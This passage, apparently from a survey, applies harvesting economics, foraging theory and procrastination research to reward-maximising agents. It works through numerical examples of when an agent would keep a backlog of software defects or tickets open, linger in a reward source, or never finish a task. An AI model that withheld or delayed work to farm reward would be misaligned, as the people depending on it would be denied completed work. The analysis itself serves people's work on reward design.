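Here π is the owner's profit per period. The numerator, $\pi_x$, is the profit that one more unit of stock adds by making the harvest easier, and $\pi_h$ is the profit on the last unit harvested. Suppose that finding a defect reduces the agent's profit by 10/*x*, which is 0.2 with 50 defects in the backlog and 1 with ten. At δ = 0.05, the stock the agent keeps rises from 37.5 to about 45.3, because searching reduces profit less when the backlog is large.

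Below ten defects, each fix takes more effort than the point it earns is worth. Even the most impatient agent would stop there, since fixing the last nine would lose it about 19 points in total. It would leave the ten defects open because they aren't worth finding, though a designer might suspect it of preserving them. A larger reward for the last few fixes would get them done, but it would not by itself stop a patient agent from holding 45 defects in reserve.

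Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, prove that an owner may conserve a stock even when the discount rate exceeds its growth rate at every level, but only if the stock affects returns strongly enough. In their numerical example, one more unit of stock adds at most about 0.37 to growth, so a rule that compared only growth with the discount rate would call for liquidation at any rate above 37 percent. But because the owner's returns also fall when little stock is left, the owner still conserves a large stock at a discount rate of 45 percent, though not a small one. At 47 percent, the owner exterminates small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. An owner with a large stock gains so little from leaving any of it that the remainder would be too small to be worth conserving, so the owner takes it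 all at once.

*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) also shows that the best plan can depend on the starting stock. Cropper assumes that each extra unit harvested in the same period adds less benefit than the one before, which gives the owner a reason to spread the harvest out. If the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is still optimal for small enough initial stocks, but the best plan from a larger stock can lead to a lasting population. A defect-fixing agent whose reward per fix fell with each additional fix in the same period would have a similar reason to spread out its fixes.

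Cropper's other result is for species with a minimum viable stock, below which the population shrinks even without harvesting. An owner who starts just above that minimum should harvest everything, at any discount rate, if it is profitable to harvest some of the animals below the minimum. The stock grows so slowly near the minimum that it would take too long to become valuable.

The range of stocks for which this holds can be very narrow. In a linear version with F(x) = 0.2(x − 10)(1 − x/100), the minimum is 10, and with δ still at 0.05, liquidation is the better choice only for stocks below about 10.04. From 11 units, liquidation yields 11, while letting the stock grow to its best level is worth about 25. Since a backlog contains a whole number of defects, the exception would hardly ever apply to it with these numbers.

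Random growth makes the comparison between growth and discounting less reliable. In *On risk aversion and the theory of optimal management of renewable resources*, Mitra and Roy study a resource that, at low stock levels, grows faster than the discount rate after every possible random shock. Under optimal management, a small stock would always recover if growth were not random, but with random growth its fate can depend on how strongly the owner dislikes risk. In numerical results from *Discount Factors and Risk Aversion in Managing Random Fish Populations* (Mendelssohn, 1982), changing risk aversion altered the best harvesting strategy significantly, while changing the discount factor made little difference. Those results come from one simple model of fish populations, but they suggest that an agent's discount factor alone may be a poor predictor of how much it will preserve.

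Lande and co-authors concluded that even at discount rates below the critical value from models without randomness, the best strategy "will often be immediate harvesting to extinction" (quoted in Alvarez and Hening, 2018, *Optimal Sustainable Harvesting of Populations in Random Environments*). Lande and co-authors saw this as a reason to avoid discounting altogether when planning the use of biological resources.

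Alvarez and Hening follow that advice and maximise the long-run average harvest. Extinction can't be optimal under this objective, because it makes the long-run average zero. The best plan is to leave the population alone until it reaches a threshold, then harvest just enough to keep it from rising further. They also prove that stronger random fluctuations raise the threshold and lower the average harvest.

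When they bring discounting back, a higher discount rate lowers the threshold, which agrees with the table above. Their proofs assume that an unharvested population never dies out and that discounting is too mild to make immediate liquidation the best plan. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Lande and co-authors, because it covers only how an owner who keeps a stock adjusts its size, not whether the owner should keep one.

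Some algorithms for continuing tasks maximise average reward per step. An agent with this objective is like Alvarez and Hening's owner who does not discount the future. A one-off completion bonus, however large, would not lead it to finish the task, because a single reward adds nothing to an average over an unlimited future.

### Learning to harvest

All of these results describe optimal policies. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, compared optimal policies with those an agent learns by trial and error. They derived equations for the average course of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent gradually corrects its estimates of future reward. The equations assume that the agent gathers unlimited experience before each policy change, which removes random variation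 between runs.

In one test problem, an agent harvests a resource with logistic growth, at a growth rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9. The stock has between six and nine levels, depending on the version. In each period, the agent can harvest nothing, 80 percent of the most that the resource can regrow in one period, or 120 percent of that amount. The larger harvest earns more immediately unless the stock is or becomes fully degraded, in which case the agent receives only a tenth of the usual reward for a harvest. Because the resource can recover from that state, the experiment concerns how much stock an agent keeps, not whether it would ever destroy the source.

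Barfuss and Mann write that the optimal policy depends on γ, and that its average reward approaches the maximum as γ approaches 1. They don't list the policy for different values of γ, but the sole owner's rule shows roughly how it would change. In discrete steps, the rule's condition becomes $F'(x^*) = 1/\gamma - 1$. If their model had no random fluctuations or penalties and allowed harvests of any size, an agent with γ = 0.9 would leave a stock of about 43 percent of capacity after each harvest. This would rise toward 50 percent as γ approaches 1, and an agent with γ below about 0.56 would take everything.

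The move from 43 to 50 percent would raise the average harvest by only about 2 percent. In the version with nine stock levels, Barfuss and Mann found a difference of about that size. The optimal policy for γ = 0.9 earned 0.3 percent more on average than the learning agent, and the policy with the highest average reward earned 2.4 percent more. With eight levels the figures were 0 and 1.9 percent, and with seven levels both were 1.3 percent. In these versions, then, the agent had learned to conserve the resource almost as profitably as theory allows. (For six levels they list a gain of 25 percent for the highest-average policy, which is so far out of line with the rest that it may be a misprint.)

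They also tested agents that couldn't tell some neighbouring stock levels apart. Most of these agents settled on a policy roughly 10 percent faster than the agent that saw every level, but most also ended with a lower reward. A few with intermediate detail earned about 1 percent more. Having less information never helps a perfectly rational decision-maker, but it can help a learning agent, which is not perfectly rational. Barfuss and Mann conclude that the successful groupings made the agent behave as though it were more patient than its discount factor implied. An agent can therefore preserve slightly more than γ predicts, even if its reward is unchanged. The researchers found no obvious pattern in which groupings did this.

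### Several agents sharing one source

An owner leaves a unit to grow because the owner will harvest the growth, and that reason weakens when others can take the unit first. Suppose several agents share the backlog of 37.5 defects, each earns points only for its own fixes, and any of them could clear the whole backlog at once. If two agents hold back and split the yield, each has a return of about 46.9, which is more than the 37.5 it could get by clearing the backlog alone. Restraint can last only while each expects it of the other. With three agents, the share falls to 31.25, and each does better to clear the backlog whatever the others do. In Hatcher's account of a fishery open to all, competing firms keep harvesting until the last unit brings no profit, as if their discount rate were infinite. Competition therefore helps the designer of the defect-fixing task, because the agents clear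 the backlog, or at least reduce it to the ten defects that earn too little to be worth finding. The effect disappears if the designer rewards every agent for the team's total number of fixes, since the agents then have the same incentive as a sole owner.

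## Exhaustible reward sources and the decision to leave

A fishery owner leaves fish in the water because they breed, but a barrel of oil left in the ground for a year is still one barrel. The stock's growth $F(x)$ is zero at every level, so the return on the last unit left in place is below any positive discount rate, and under the harvesting rule the owner should take everything. Yet mines and oil fields often stay in production for decades. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out what would make their owners willing to wait.

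### Hotelling's rule

If a barrel doesn't multiply, it has to become more valuable. Say it sells at a market price *p* and costs *c* to extract, so the owner keeps the net price *p* − *c*. Tannira and Bettencourt derive Hotelling's rule from their comparison of growth with discounting. An owner whose net price is rising faster than the discount rate δ gains by waiting, and one whose net price is rising more slowly gains by selling everything now. But if every owner sold now, the price would collapse. Owners spread their sales over time only if they gain nothing by changing the date, which requires

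$$\frac{1}{p-c}\,\frac{d(p-c)}{dt} = \delta.$$

Suppose a barrel sells for 60 and costs 20 to extract. At a discount rate of 0.05 per year, the net price of 40 has to reach about 42.05 a year later. If the extraction cost stays the same, the market price rises only 3.4 percent, from 60 to 62.05. The rule fixes how fast the net price rises, and the size of the stock determines its starting level.

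A single agent with a fixed reward per unit has no such reason to wait. Each unit earns 1 whenever the agent takes it, but a reward delayed by one step is worth only γ times as much. With a stock of 10 and γ = 0.9, taking everything at once has a return of 10, while taking one unit per step has a return of 6.51. A higher γ narrows the gap, to 10 against 9.96 at γ = 0.999, but taking everything at once stays better until γ = 1, where the returns are equal.

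If defects didn't multiply, the agent that kept 37 or 38 software defects open would therefore have no reason to hold back. Given a fixed list of ten and the same point for each fix, it would clear the list as fast as it could, even without a completion bonus, so a reward for each fix is not enough on its own to make an agent preserve defects.

### What makes an agent stretch a finite stock

The simplest reason for a stock to last is a limit on how much the agent can take per step, which is different from the limit on total reward that some experimenters use. With a limit of two units per step, a stock of 10 lasts five steps and the return falls to 8.19. This isn't preservation, because the agent takes as much as it can at each step, but someone who didn't know about the limit might suspect that it was.

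A reward per unit that rises over time gives the agent a reason to hold back. At γ = 0.9, waiting another step is worthwhile only if the reward grows by more than 11.1 percent in that step, since 1/0.9 is about 1.111. For example, a help desk might give an agent a reward of 1 for closing a new ticket, plus 0.3 for every step the ticket has waited. With ten new tickets, the agent would wait six steps and then close them all together, for a return of about 14.9, compared with 10 for closing them immediately. This is preservation, since the agent could have finished at the start, but it ends once the reward per ticket grows too slowly to offset the discount.

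The remaining reason is that each additional unit taken in the same step may add less reward than the one before. Tannira and Bettencourt solve the case in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the amount taken. If the agent takes $x_0$ now and $x_1$ in the next step, moving a tiny amount from now to then costs it $1/x_0$ per unit and gains it $\gamma/x_1$. At the best plan these are equal, so

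$$x_1 = \gamma x_0,$$

and the same holds for every later pair of steps. The amounts taken over all time add up to $x_0/(1-\gamma)$. With a stock of 10 and γ = 0.9, the first amount must therefore be 1.

The agent takes a tenth of the remaining stock at each step, so it takes 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Less than one unit remains after 22 steps and less than a tenth of a unit after 44, but the stock never reaches zero. If the task is to exhaust the stock, the agent never completes it, even though it could do so at any step. The marginal reward, 1/*x*, rises by 11.1 percent per step as the agent takes less, just as the market price under Hotelling's rule rises when owners sell less.

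The logarithm is negative for amounts below 1 and falls to minus infinity at zero, so the agent must never reach a step with nothing left to take. If emptying the stock led to a terminal state, no such step would follow. The agent would then empty the stock in three steps, taking about 3.7, 3.3 and 3.0 units, for a return of 3.27. Taking all ten units at once would return 2.30. Spreading them over infinitely many steps would return about −9.5, because every step after the first would bring a negative reward.

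With a square root in place of the logarithm, rewards are never negative, and the agent avoids finishing even if an empty stock is terminal. It takes 1.9 units, then 1.54, then 1.25, for a return of 7.25, compared with 3.16 for taking the whole stock at once. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the agent always gains by saving a little stock for the next step. The function ln(1 + *x*) has a finite slope at zero, so diminishing rewards delay completion without preventing it. With that reward, the agent takes about 2.06 units first, then a little less each time, and empties the stock on the eleventh step.

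Stocks that come in whole units, such as tickets or defects, have the same effect. An agent cannot split its last ticket, and under the square-root reward it gains nothing by leaving a step empty, so ten tickets would last at most ten steps.

### When to leave a declining source

So far the agent has had only one reward source. A bird feeding in a bush can fly to another bush once the berries become hard to find. Biologists call such a source a patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, the standard rule for when to leave a patch.

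Let *g*(*t*) be the total reward the animal has collected after spending time *t* in a patch, and let *T* be the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, the average reward per unit of time is

$$\frac{g(t)}{t+T}.$$

Staying a moment longer raises this average if the patch currently gives reward faster than the average, and lowers it otherwise. The best time to leave, $t^*$, is therefore when the two are equal:

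$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+T}.$$

The travel time counts in the denominator even though the animal earns nothing while travelling. An animal that compared the patch only with what it could earn inside other patches would leave too early.

Suppose a patch gives a reward of 10 in the first step and 80 percent of the previous reward in each later step. The agent should leave when the next reward would be below the average reward per step.

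| Steps of travel | Rewards taken before leaving | Average per step | Next reward if it stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.10 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.32 | 2.10 |

Richer alternatives make the agent leave earlier, as nearer ones do. If the other patches gave twice as much as this one, and all patches were three steps apart, the average reward elsewhere would be about 8.43 per step. The agent would take the first reward of 10 and leave before the second, which is 8.

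An agent that leaves after four steps has taken 29.5 of the 50 units the patch could ever give. If its task was to empty the patch, it has abandoned the task. But it isn't preserving the patch, because it doesn't hold back while it is there and may never return.

The same reasoning applies when the alternative is a completion bonus. With a constant reward, the best plan was to finish at once or never. If the bonus *R* is 50, γ is 0.99, and the ongoing reward starts at 1 but shrinks by 5 percent with each draw, delaying completion by another step is worthwhile only while the reward is above (1 − γ)*R*, or 0.50. The agent therefore takes 14 rewards and then finishes, for a return of about 53.1. With no bonus and nothing to move on to, the agent would keep drawing as long as the source gave any reward.

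Charnov's rule maximises average reward, but most learning agents discount future reward. For an agent three steps from the next patch, discounting favours staying, because the present patch gives reward now. In the example above, the best stay lengthens from four rewards to five at γ = 0.9 and to six at γ = 0.8. Heavier discounting had the opposite effect on the agent that could collect a completion bonus in a single step, because it made finishing more attractive. Predicting whether an agent will linger therefore requires knowing both its discount factor and how far away the alternative reward is.

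### Learning agents in patches

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) tested how closely trained agents follow these rules. The agents moved around a simulated flat world, 32 metres square, with two dome-shaped patches. An agent inside a patch received a reward that started at 1/30 per step and shrank by about 1 percent with each step there. Entering one patch restored the other to its full reward. The patches darkened as their reward shrank, so the agents could see how much was left.

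The researchers trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount settings, in episodes of 3,600 steps. They varied the distance between patches during training, then tested every agent on 50 episodes at each of four distances from 6 to 12 metres. On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps, when its reward had fallen to roughly 30 percent of its starting level, and spent 58 steps travelling without any reward. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. The agents therefore learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to give up a reward they were receiving for a better one some distance away.

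The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. Wispinski and colleagues then simulated the choice between staying and leaving using each agent's own discount factor. Compared with this simulation, the agents stayed an average of 0.9 steps too long, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. As expected, agents that discounted future rewards less were closer to the original theorem's predictions.

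Discounting thus accounts for nearly all of the average overstay, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. Even after the correction, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. They had learned to adjust to distance, but not by enough. The experiment shows that learners can leave a declining source, but because the world contained no task to complete, it does not show whether they would leave if doing so ended all further reward.

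### Why people and animals stay too long

People show a similar bias in a game that Constantino and Daw developed for *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015). The player sees an apple tree and chooses whether to harvest it again or walk to a new one. Each harvest yields fewer apples than the last, but the player picks nothing while walking. In a later version, described in *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, players earned money for their apples over four blocks of six and a half minutes. The walk took 6 or 12 seconds, and the depletion rate was either steep (0.88) or shallow (0.94).

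Wispinski and colleagues' summary of this research reports that people stay longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes, but that the discrepancy shrinks considerably once researchers account for discounting or risk aversion. Discounting cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because people gathering mushrooms in the wild leave at about the time the theorem prescribes without any discounting. Wispinski and colleagues consider the difference between laboratory and field unexplained.

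*Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalyses two other human experiments. In one, 39 people collected milk from fields whose yield declined by about 7 percent per second, and travelling between fields always took six seconds. They spent half the session in a rich environment, where high-yield fields were common, and half in a poor one. Using the values listed in the paper, the best time to leave a medium-yield field under the theorem is about 9.6 seconds in the rich environment and 11.8 in the poor one. Participants stayed longer in the poor environment, as predicted, but they overstayed in both. In the other experiment, 29 people collected berries and also overstayed.

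Their leaving times also varied widely. Across the experiments, the standard deviation was typically 20 to 50 percent of the average stay, even for the same person in the same kind of patch, and it didn't shrink between the first and second halves of the session. A model in which the chance of leaving rises as the reward falls, but never becomes a certainty, reproduced this variation. Some individual overstays are therefore just random choices. But randomness alone need not make the average stay longer or shorter, and Scholey and colleagues mention that overstaying may be a way to compensate for the randomness.

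Some apparent errors may also arise because the theorem assumes that the forager already knows the average reward elsewhere, which people may not. *Overharvesting in human patch foraging* attributes overstaying partly to people's rational attempts to learn how their environment is structured. If that is right, comparing people with a fully informed forager overstates how badly they choose.

Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues (2020), in *R-learning in actor-critic model*, proposed that animals compare the next reward with an average of their own past rewards that gives recent ones more weight. Thirsty mice ran between two water ports. The first drop at a port was 12 or 18 microlitres, depending on the session, and each further drop was 80 percent of the one before. Switching ports took about a second and restored the drop to its full size. Mice left at a larger drop size in the 18-microlitre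 sessions, as the marginal value theorem implies.

When the researchers chose the size of the first drop at random from 6, 12 and 18 microlitres, the mice left while the drops were still relatively big if the first had been large. Under the theorem, the first drop should not have changed their leaving point, because the session average was the same whichever drop came first. A fading average explains the shift, because a large drop raises the standard by which the mouse judges the next few. This rule fitted data from seven mice better than the original theorem did, with each reward counting for about 87 percent as much as the one after it.

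Shuvaev and colleagues also use the fading average to explain overstaying. They argue that the average falls along with the current reward while the animal stays, so the two take longer to meet. But for a fixed first drop, their formula implies that a fading average makes the animal leave earlier. They treat the cost of switching as a loss at the start of each visit, and a fading average gives that loss less weight than the rewards that follow. With a first drop of 3 microlitres and their fitted switching cost of 4, a mouse that followed the theorem would take five drops, while one that used the fading average would take four. Their rule explains well how recent rewards affect leaving, but it doesn't explain why animals stay too long.

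Experiments with rats come closer to separating the possible causes. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, had eight rats press a lever for sugar water. Each patch started at 60, 90 or 120 microlitres and gave 8 microlitres less with every press, and moving to a new patch took 10 or 30 seconds. The rats stayed longer when the patch was richer or when moving took longer, as they should, but on average they made 3.4 presses too many before leaving.

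The researchers next doubled both the rewards and all the delays. This left the reward per second unchanged, so an animal that maximised it would have behaved as before. The rats instead made about 1.9 more presses per patch. They may have discounted later rewards, or they may not have valued a double portion at exactly twice a single one.

To tell these explanations apart, Kane and colleagues moved three seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, keeping the total time per press the same. The rats left about 2.3 presses earlier, even though the value of a portion of sugar water doesn't depend on when the wait occurs. Discounting would have this effect, because it makes the delayed reward less attractive, and so would failing to notice the wait after the reward. But when the researchers lengthened that later wait from 3 to 12 seconds for eight other rats, they left 1.4 presses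 earlier, roughly the adjustment the theorem requires, so they had not ignored it.

That leaves discounting as the best-supported explanation for the rats, though not at the constant rate that γ represents. Kane and colleagues got the best fit across all their experiments with a quasi-hyperbolic model, which has separate terms for short-term and long-term rewards. They also offered the rats a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. For some rats, discounting estimated from patch-leaving explained these choices just as well as discounting estimated from the choices themselves.

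## Procrastination and how it is learned

The rats that overstayed in a patch were collecting sugar water, but people also put off jobs when waiting earns them nothing. Procrastination means putting off an act that the agent's own objective calls for at some time. Researchers use the word for several situations that have little in common. In some, the agent is making a mistake by its own standards, and in others delay is its best plan. Most involve no reward source, but someone who sees only an unfinished task could mistake any of them for an attempt to preserve one.

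### A button that is worth more later

Suppose an agent that does not discount future rewards can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a reward of *t*. Waiting one more step always adds 1 to the reward, so there is no best time to press. The agent keeps waiting, never presses, and gets no reward.

An agent can procrastinate even when the reward is bounded. If pressing at step *t* gives 1 − (1/2)^*t*, the reward climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9990 and pressing at step 11 gives 0.9995, so waiting still looks better.

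Many learning algorithms would make the same error. They assign each state the value of the best option available there, which for this second button means

$$V(t) = \max\{\,1-(1/2)^t,\; V(t+1)\,\}.$$

A value of 1 at every step satisfies the equation, and 1 is also the correct upper limit on what the agent can get. But an agent that always picks the higher-valued option will then always wait.

Discounting solves the problem in both examples. At γ = 0.99, the best times to press the first button are steps 99 and 100, which are equally good and fall on either side of the waiting rule's 1/δ. The best time to press the second button is step 6. Whenever the prize has an upper limit and γ is below 1, the discounted prize eventually shrinks towards zero, so some step must be best. But if the prize keeps growing faster than it is discounted, for example by 2 percent per step at γ = 0.99, the agent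 again waits forever.

Waiting can also do active harm. If each step of delay subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward, pressing the first button still gains more than that per step, so an agent that doesn't discount keeps delaying. In a gambling version, the agent starts with a prize of 1 and can either take it or toss a coin that triples the prize on heads and destroys it on tails. Another toss always raises the expected prize by half. After ten tosses the expected prize is about 57.7, but the chance that anything is left is less than one in a thousand. An agent that keeps tossing will almost surely lose everything.

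For the unbounded button, the designer could impose a stopping rule, such as pressing at step 1,000. That is better than never pressing, but pressing at step 1,001 is better still. Randomising doesn't help. Suppose the agent presses at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It will eventually press with probability 1, and its expected reward is infinite because each possibility adds 1. Yet moving every possible press one step later would earn 1 more in every case, so any choice of stopping rule is arbitrary. This hardly matters for the bounded button, because waiting ten steps secures 99.9 percent of the limit.

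At each step, waiting is better than pressing the button immediately, but an agent that always waits gets the worst possible result. Never pressing is therefore a mistake, even though no policy is optimal. The button gives reward only once and the agent collects nothing while it waits, so it isn't preserving a reward source. By contrast, an agent that prefers an endless stream of small rewards to a bonus does receive those rewards.

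### A horizon that moves

Limiting how far ahead the agent looks can also make it press, but only if the horizon is fixed. An agent that cares only about the first ten steps presses the first button at step 10. If the horizon instead stays ten steps ahead of the agent, the agent plans at step 0 to press at step 10, plans at step 1 to press at step 11, and never presses.

A moving horizon has the same effect when there is a reward source. Take the agent that earns 1 per step and a bonus of 50 for finishing, and suppose it counts only rewards from the next ten steps, without discounting. Finishing now earns 50, while collecting nine rewards and finishing on the tenth step earns 59, so it waits. One step later it faces the same comparison and waits again. Even a reward of 0.01 per step would keep it waiting, although it would need 5,000 steps to collect as much as the bonus it could have had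 at the start.

This agent is both preserving a reward source and procrastinating, since it always plans to collect the bonus but never carries out the plan. No bonus is large enough to make it finish, although a large enough bonus would make an agent with a constant discount factor do so.

### Leaving the task to a trusted successor

An agent may also put off a task because it trusts its later self to do it. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares analyse this problem in agents that can rewrite their own programs. They call it the procrastination paradox, after a 2013 technical report by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

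The agent's goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves its program unchanged. By default it presses. It does nothing only if it can prove that doing nothing is at least as good. The argument for doing nothing runs as follows:

1. If the agent doesn't press now, its next self will face the same choice.
2. The next self will either press or have a proof that someone will press later.
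3. Whatever the next self can prove is true.
4. So someone will press the button in either case, and the agent can safely do nothing now.

Every later self can use the same argument, so nobody ever presses.

The third premise causes the problem. Each self relies on the next one's proof, so no self ever presses. Mathematical logic rules this premise out for an agent that keeps using the same theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, if such a theory proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it already proves the statement itself. A theory that proved this conditional for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that doing nothing is fine.

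Without the third premise, the argument fails and the agent presses the button. But the agent then faces a problem that Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle. It cannot approve even an obviously harmless change to its own program, because that would also require trusting the changed program's proofs.

They discuss two partial solutions. One is a hierarchy of theories in which each theory justifies trusting the one below it. An agent that starts at the seventh level and moves down one level at each step can put off pressing the button at most seven times. But it can also rewrite itself only seven times, which they find unsatisfactory.

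The other is an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound, but only for statements that a computer-checkable condition holds at every time. "The agent has not destroyed the world by time *t*", asserted for every *t*, is such a statement. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not, because no finite period of waiting could refute it. So the agent can approve any number of safe rewrites, but it can't use this limited trust to justify putting off the button. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted reward can take the permitted form.

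*Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems in this area, lists further designs. One of them, Marcello's Waterfall, is subject to the procrastination paradox because it trusts its future self to satisfy the goal. A modified version called the Consistency Waterfall avoids the paradox, as does Parametric Polymorphism.

This agent is mistaken. Its goal is to have the button pressed, and pressing it at any step would achieve that. The agent gains nothing by waiting, so there is no reward source to preserve. A small penalty for each step of delay would weaken the informal argument, because doing nothing would no longer be as good as pressing, although an agent with an inconsistent theory could still "prove" that it was.

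The evidence is entirely theoretical. Fallenstein and Soares concede that reasoning about the outside world by formal proof is unrealistic, but they still expect similar problems elsewhere. They point out that a system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities runs into the paradox in almost the same form.

### Planning to start tomorrow

Most human procrastination involves tasks that are unpleasant now and beneficial later. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) opens with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but on April 1 most people would be inclined to wait.

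A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because a person with one would rank the two options the same way whenever they were asked. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore use a model in which a person gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by an extra factor β, below 1. This model, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also best fit the rats' behaviour in patches. They call the resulting tendency present bias, and distinguish naive people, who expect not to have this bias in future, from sophisticated people, who know that they will.

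Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides on the model, gives an example in which the cost of a job grows by half at each date. With three dates, the costs are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. The person must do the job once, the reward is the same whenever they do it and comes later, β is 1/2, and there is no other discounting. The person then judges the costs as follows:

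| Date of decision | Cost of acting at date 1 | Cost of acting at date 2 | Cost of acting at date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| 2 | – | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 3 | – | – | 3.38 |

At date 1, a naive person plans to act at date 2, when the cost looks lowest. At date 2, the cost is immediate and date 3 looks better, so the person waits again and ends up with a cost of 3.375. A sophisticated person foresees at date 1 that waiting means acting at date 3. Viewed from date 1, the cost of acting at date 3 is 1.69, compared with 1.50 for acting immediately, so they do the job straight away. The naive person would have done the same if they had known what waiting would lead to, so the delay is a mistake by the standard they held at date 1.

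A naive person keeps waiting as long as the cost grows by a factor of less than 1/β from one date to the next. With a mild bias of β = 0.9, they keep waiting even if the cost rises by 10 percent a day, and after 20 days it is 6.7 times what it was at first. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when costs are immediate, even a very small bias can severely harm naive people, whereas it does little harm to sophisticated ones.

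Between these extremes, small differences in self-knowledge can change when someone acts. In another of Sarver's examples, the costs are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and β is again 1/2. Someone who expects a future β of 0.63 puts the job off until the last date, while someone who expects 0.62 does it at once. A fully sophisticated person acts at the second date. Sarver says the sophisticated person's plan looks unrealistic because it alternates between acting and waiting. He adds that a later model with uncertain costs gives more plausible results.

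The naive person in these examples isn't preserving a reward source either, since the same delay would occur if waiting brought no reward. When there is a reward source, the effect of present bias depends on when the bonus for finishing arrives. For the agent with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a bias of β = 0.5 lowers the value of the endless stream from 100 to 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5. If the agent gets its bonus the moment it finishes, any bonus above 50.5 is enough, so the bias makes finishing more likely.

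Now suppose the bonus is 150 but arrives one step after the agent finishes. An unbiased agent would still finish immediately. A naive agent with the bias values finishing now at 74.25, finishing after one more step at 74.51, and never finishing at 50.50. It therefore plans to finish at the next step, but when that step comes it makes the same plan again. It keeps the reward source open forever, even though it values finishing now more than never finishing.

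Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single constant γ, so it doesn't give an agent this bias. The example applies to people and to any artificial agent whose designers choose a different form of discounting.

### When leaving it late is the best plan

Some delay involves no inconsistency. *Procrastination in Rational Agents* (Zhang and Ma, 2019) examines an agent that chooses how much effort to put in each day. If the first bit of effort each day is the hardest, as when a person has to settle down to work, splitting a job over several days is wasteful. In the paper's example, doing everything in one day yields a net benefit of 0.60, while doing half on each of two days yields 0.43. The agent should do all the work on the last day if the reward comes only after the deadline, and on the first day if reward comes with each piece of progress.

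They found another agent that makes no mistake, because its best plan is to do nothing. This agent is a perfectionist that gets little satisfaction from unfinished work, and its work gets much harder the more it does in a day, so it shouldn't start if the deadline is too close.

An agent can also put off work because others may do it. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) defines a labour game in which a group must complete *U* units of work within *T* steps. At each step, every agent either works, which carries a small penalty, or idles. If the job is unfinished at the end, every agent receives a larger failure penalty. An agent's labour capacity is the failure penalty divided by the penalty for one unit of work, so it is the most work the agent would do to avoid failure.

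Suppose the job has ten units, each unit costs 1/12, and failure costs 1, so an agent's capacity is 12. An agent working alone completes the job at a total cost of about 0.83, and because it does not discount, the timing of its work doesn't affect that cost. If unknown others might help, each unit they do saves it 1/12, so it should give them as much time as possible. It idles until ten steps remain and then works at every step. Schiavone and colleagues call this result critical completion, meaning that someone does the final unit of work in the last possible step.

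Two such agents both start when ten steps remain, and each does one unit. Each can then see that the other is willing to work. Together they can finish the remaining eight units in four steps, so both idle until four steps remain. Each ends up doing five units, and the job is again complete only at the last moment.

Agents with a capacity below *U* never start, even if they could succeed together. For example, two agents with a capacity of six each could do five units each, and both would be better off than if the job failed. But neither could do the whole job alone, and neither has a sign that the other will join in. Schiavone and colleagues propose making the first unit of work easier, so that agents can signal their willingness with little effort.

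An experiment tested the theory by training four agents with a standard learning algorithm, giving each its own network and no discounting (γ = 1). The job had 10 to 12 units, and the deadline fell two to four steps after one agent working at every step would finish. Two agents had a capacity of 12, and the others had capacities of 6 and 2. On average over four runs of about 10,000 episodes each, the groups quickly learned to finish with almost no time left. The two agents with a capacity of 12 each did about half the work, and the other two each worked less than once per episode.

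A 90 percent discount on the first unit led the weaker agents to do about one unit each, and telling every agent the others' costs spread the work more evenly still. In both cases, the groups still tended to finish at the last moment. When agents knew each other's costs, the groups also failed more often, probably because each agent waited for the others to do the work.

The results support the theory for this setting, but the agents lose nothing by finishing late as long as they finish. Schiavone and colleagues also conclude that such agents would procrastinate forever without a hard deadline. This follows almost directly from the rules, since the penalty for failure applies only at a deadline. A bonus that lost value over time could give a capable agent a reason to act.

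The group finishes later than it could, but the agents aren't mistaken about their own interests. They are avoiding a cost, and completing the task takes no reward away from them. Schiavone and colleagues show that agents behave the same way if they earn a small reward for idling. If that reward stopped when the task was completed, the agents would also be preserving a reward source.

### What students did over a semester

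Researchers can use real deadlines to see which of these explanations applies to people. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, used records from a psychology course at New York University that required students to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 109-day semester. Students could choose when to do the hours, and they got no reward for finishing early.

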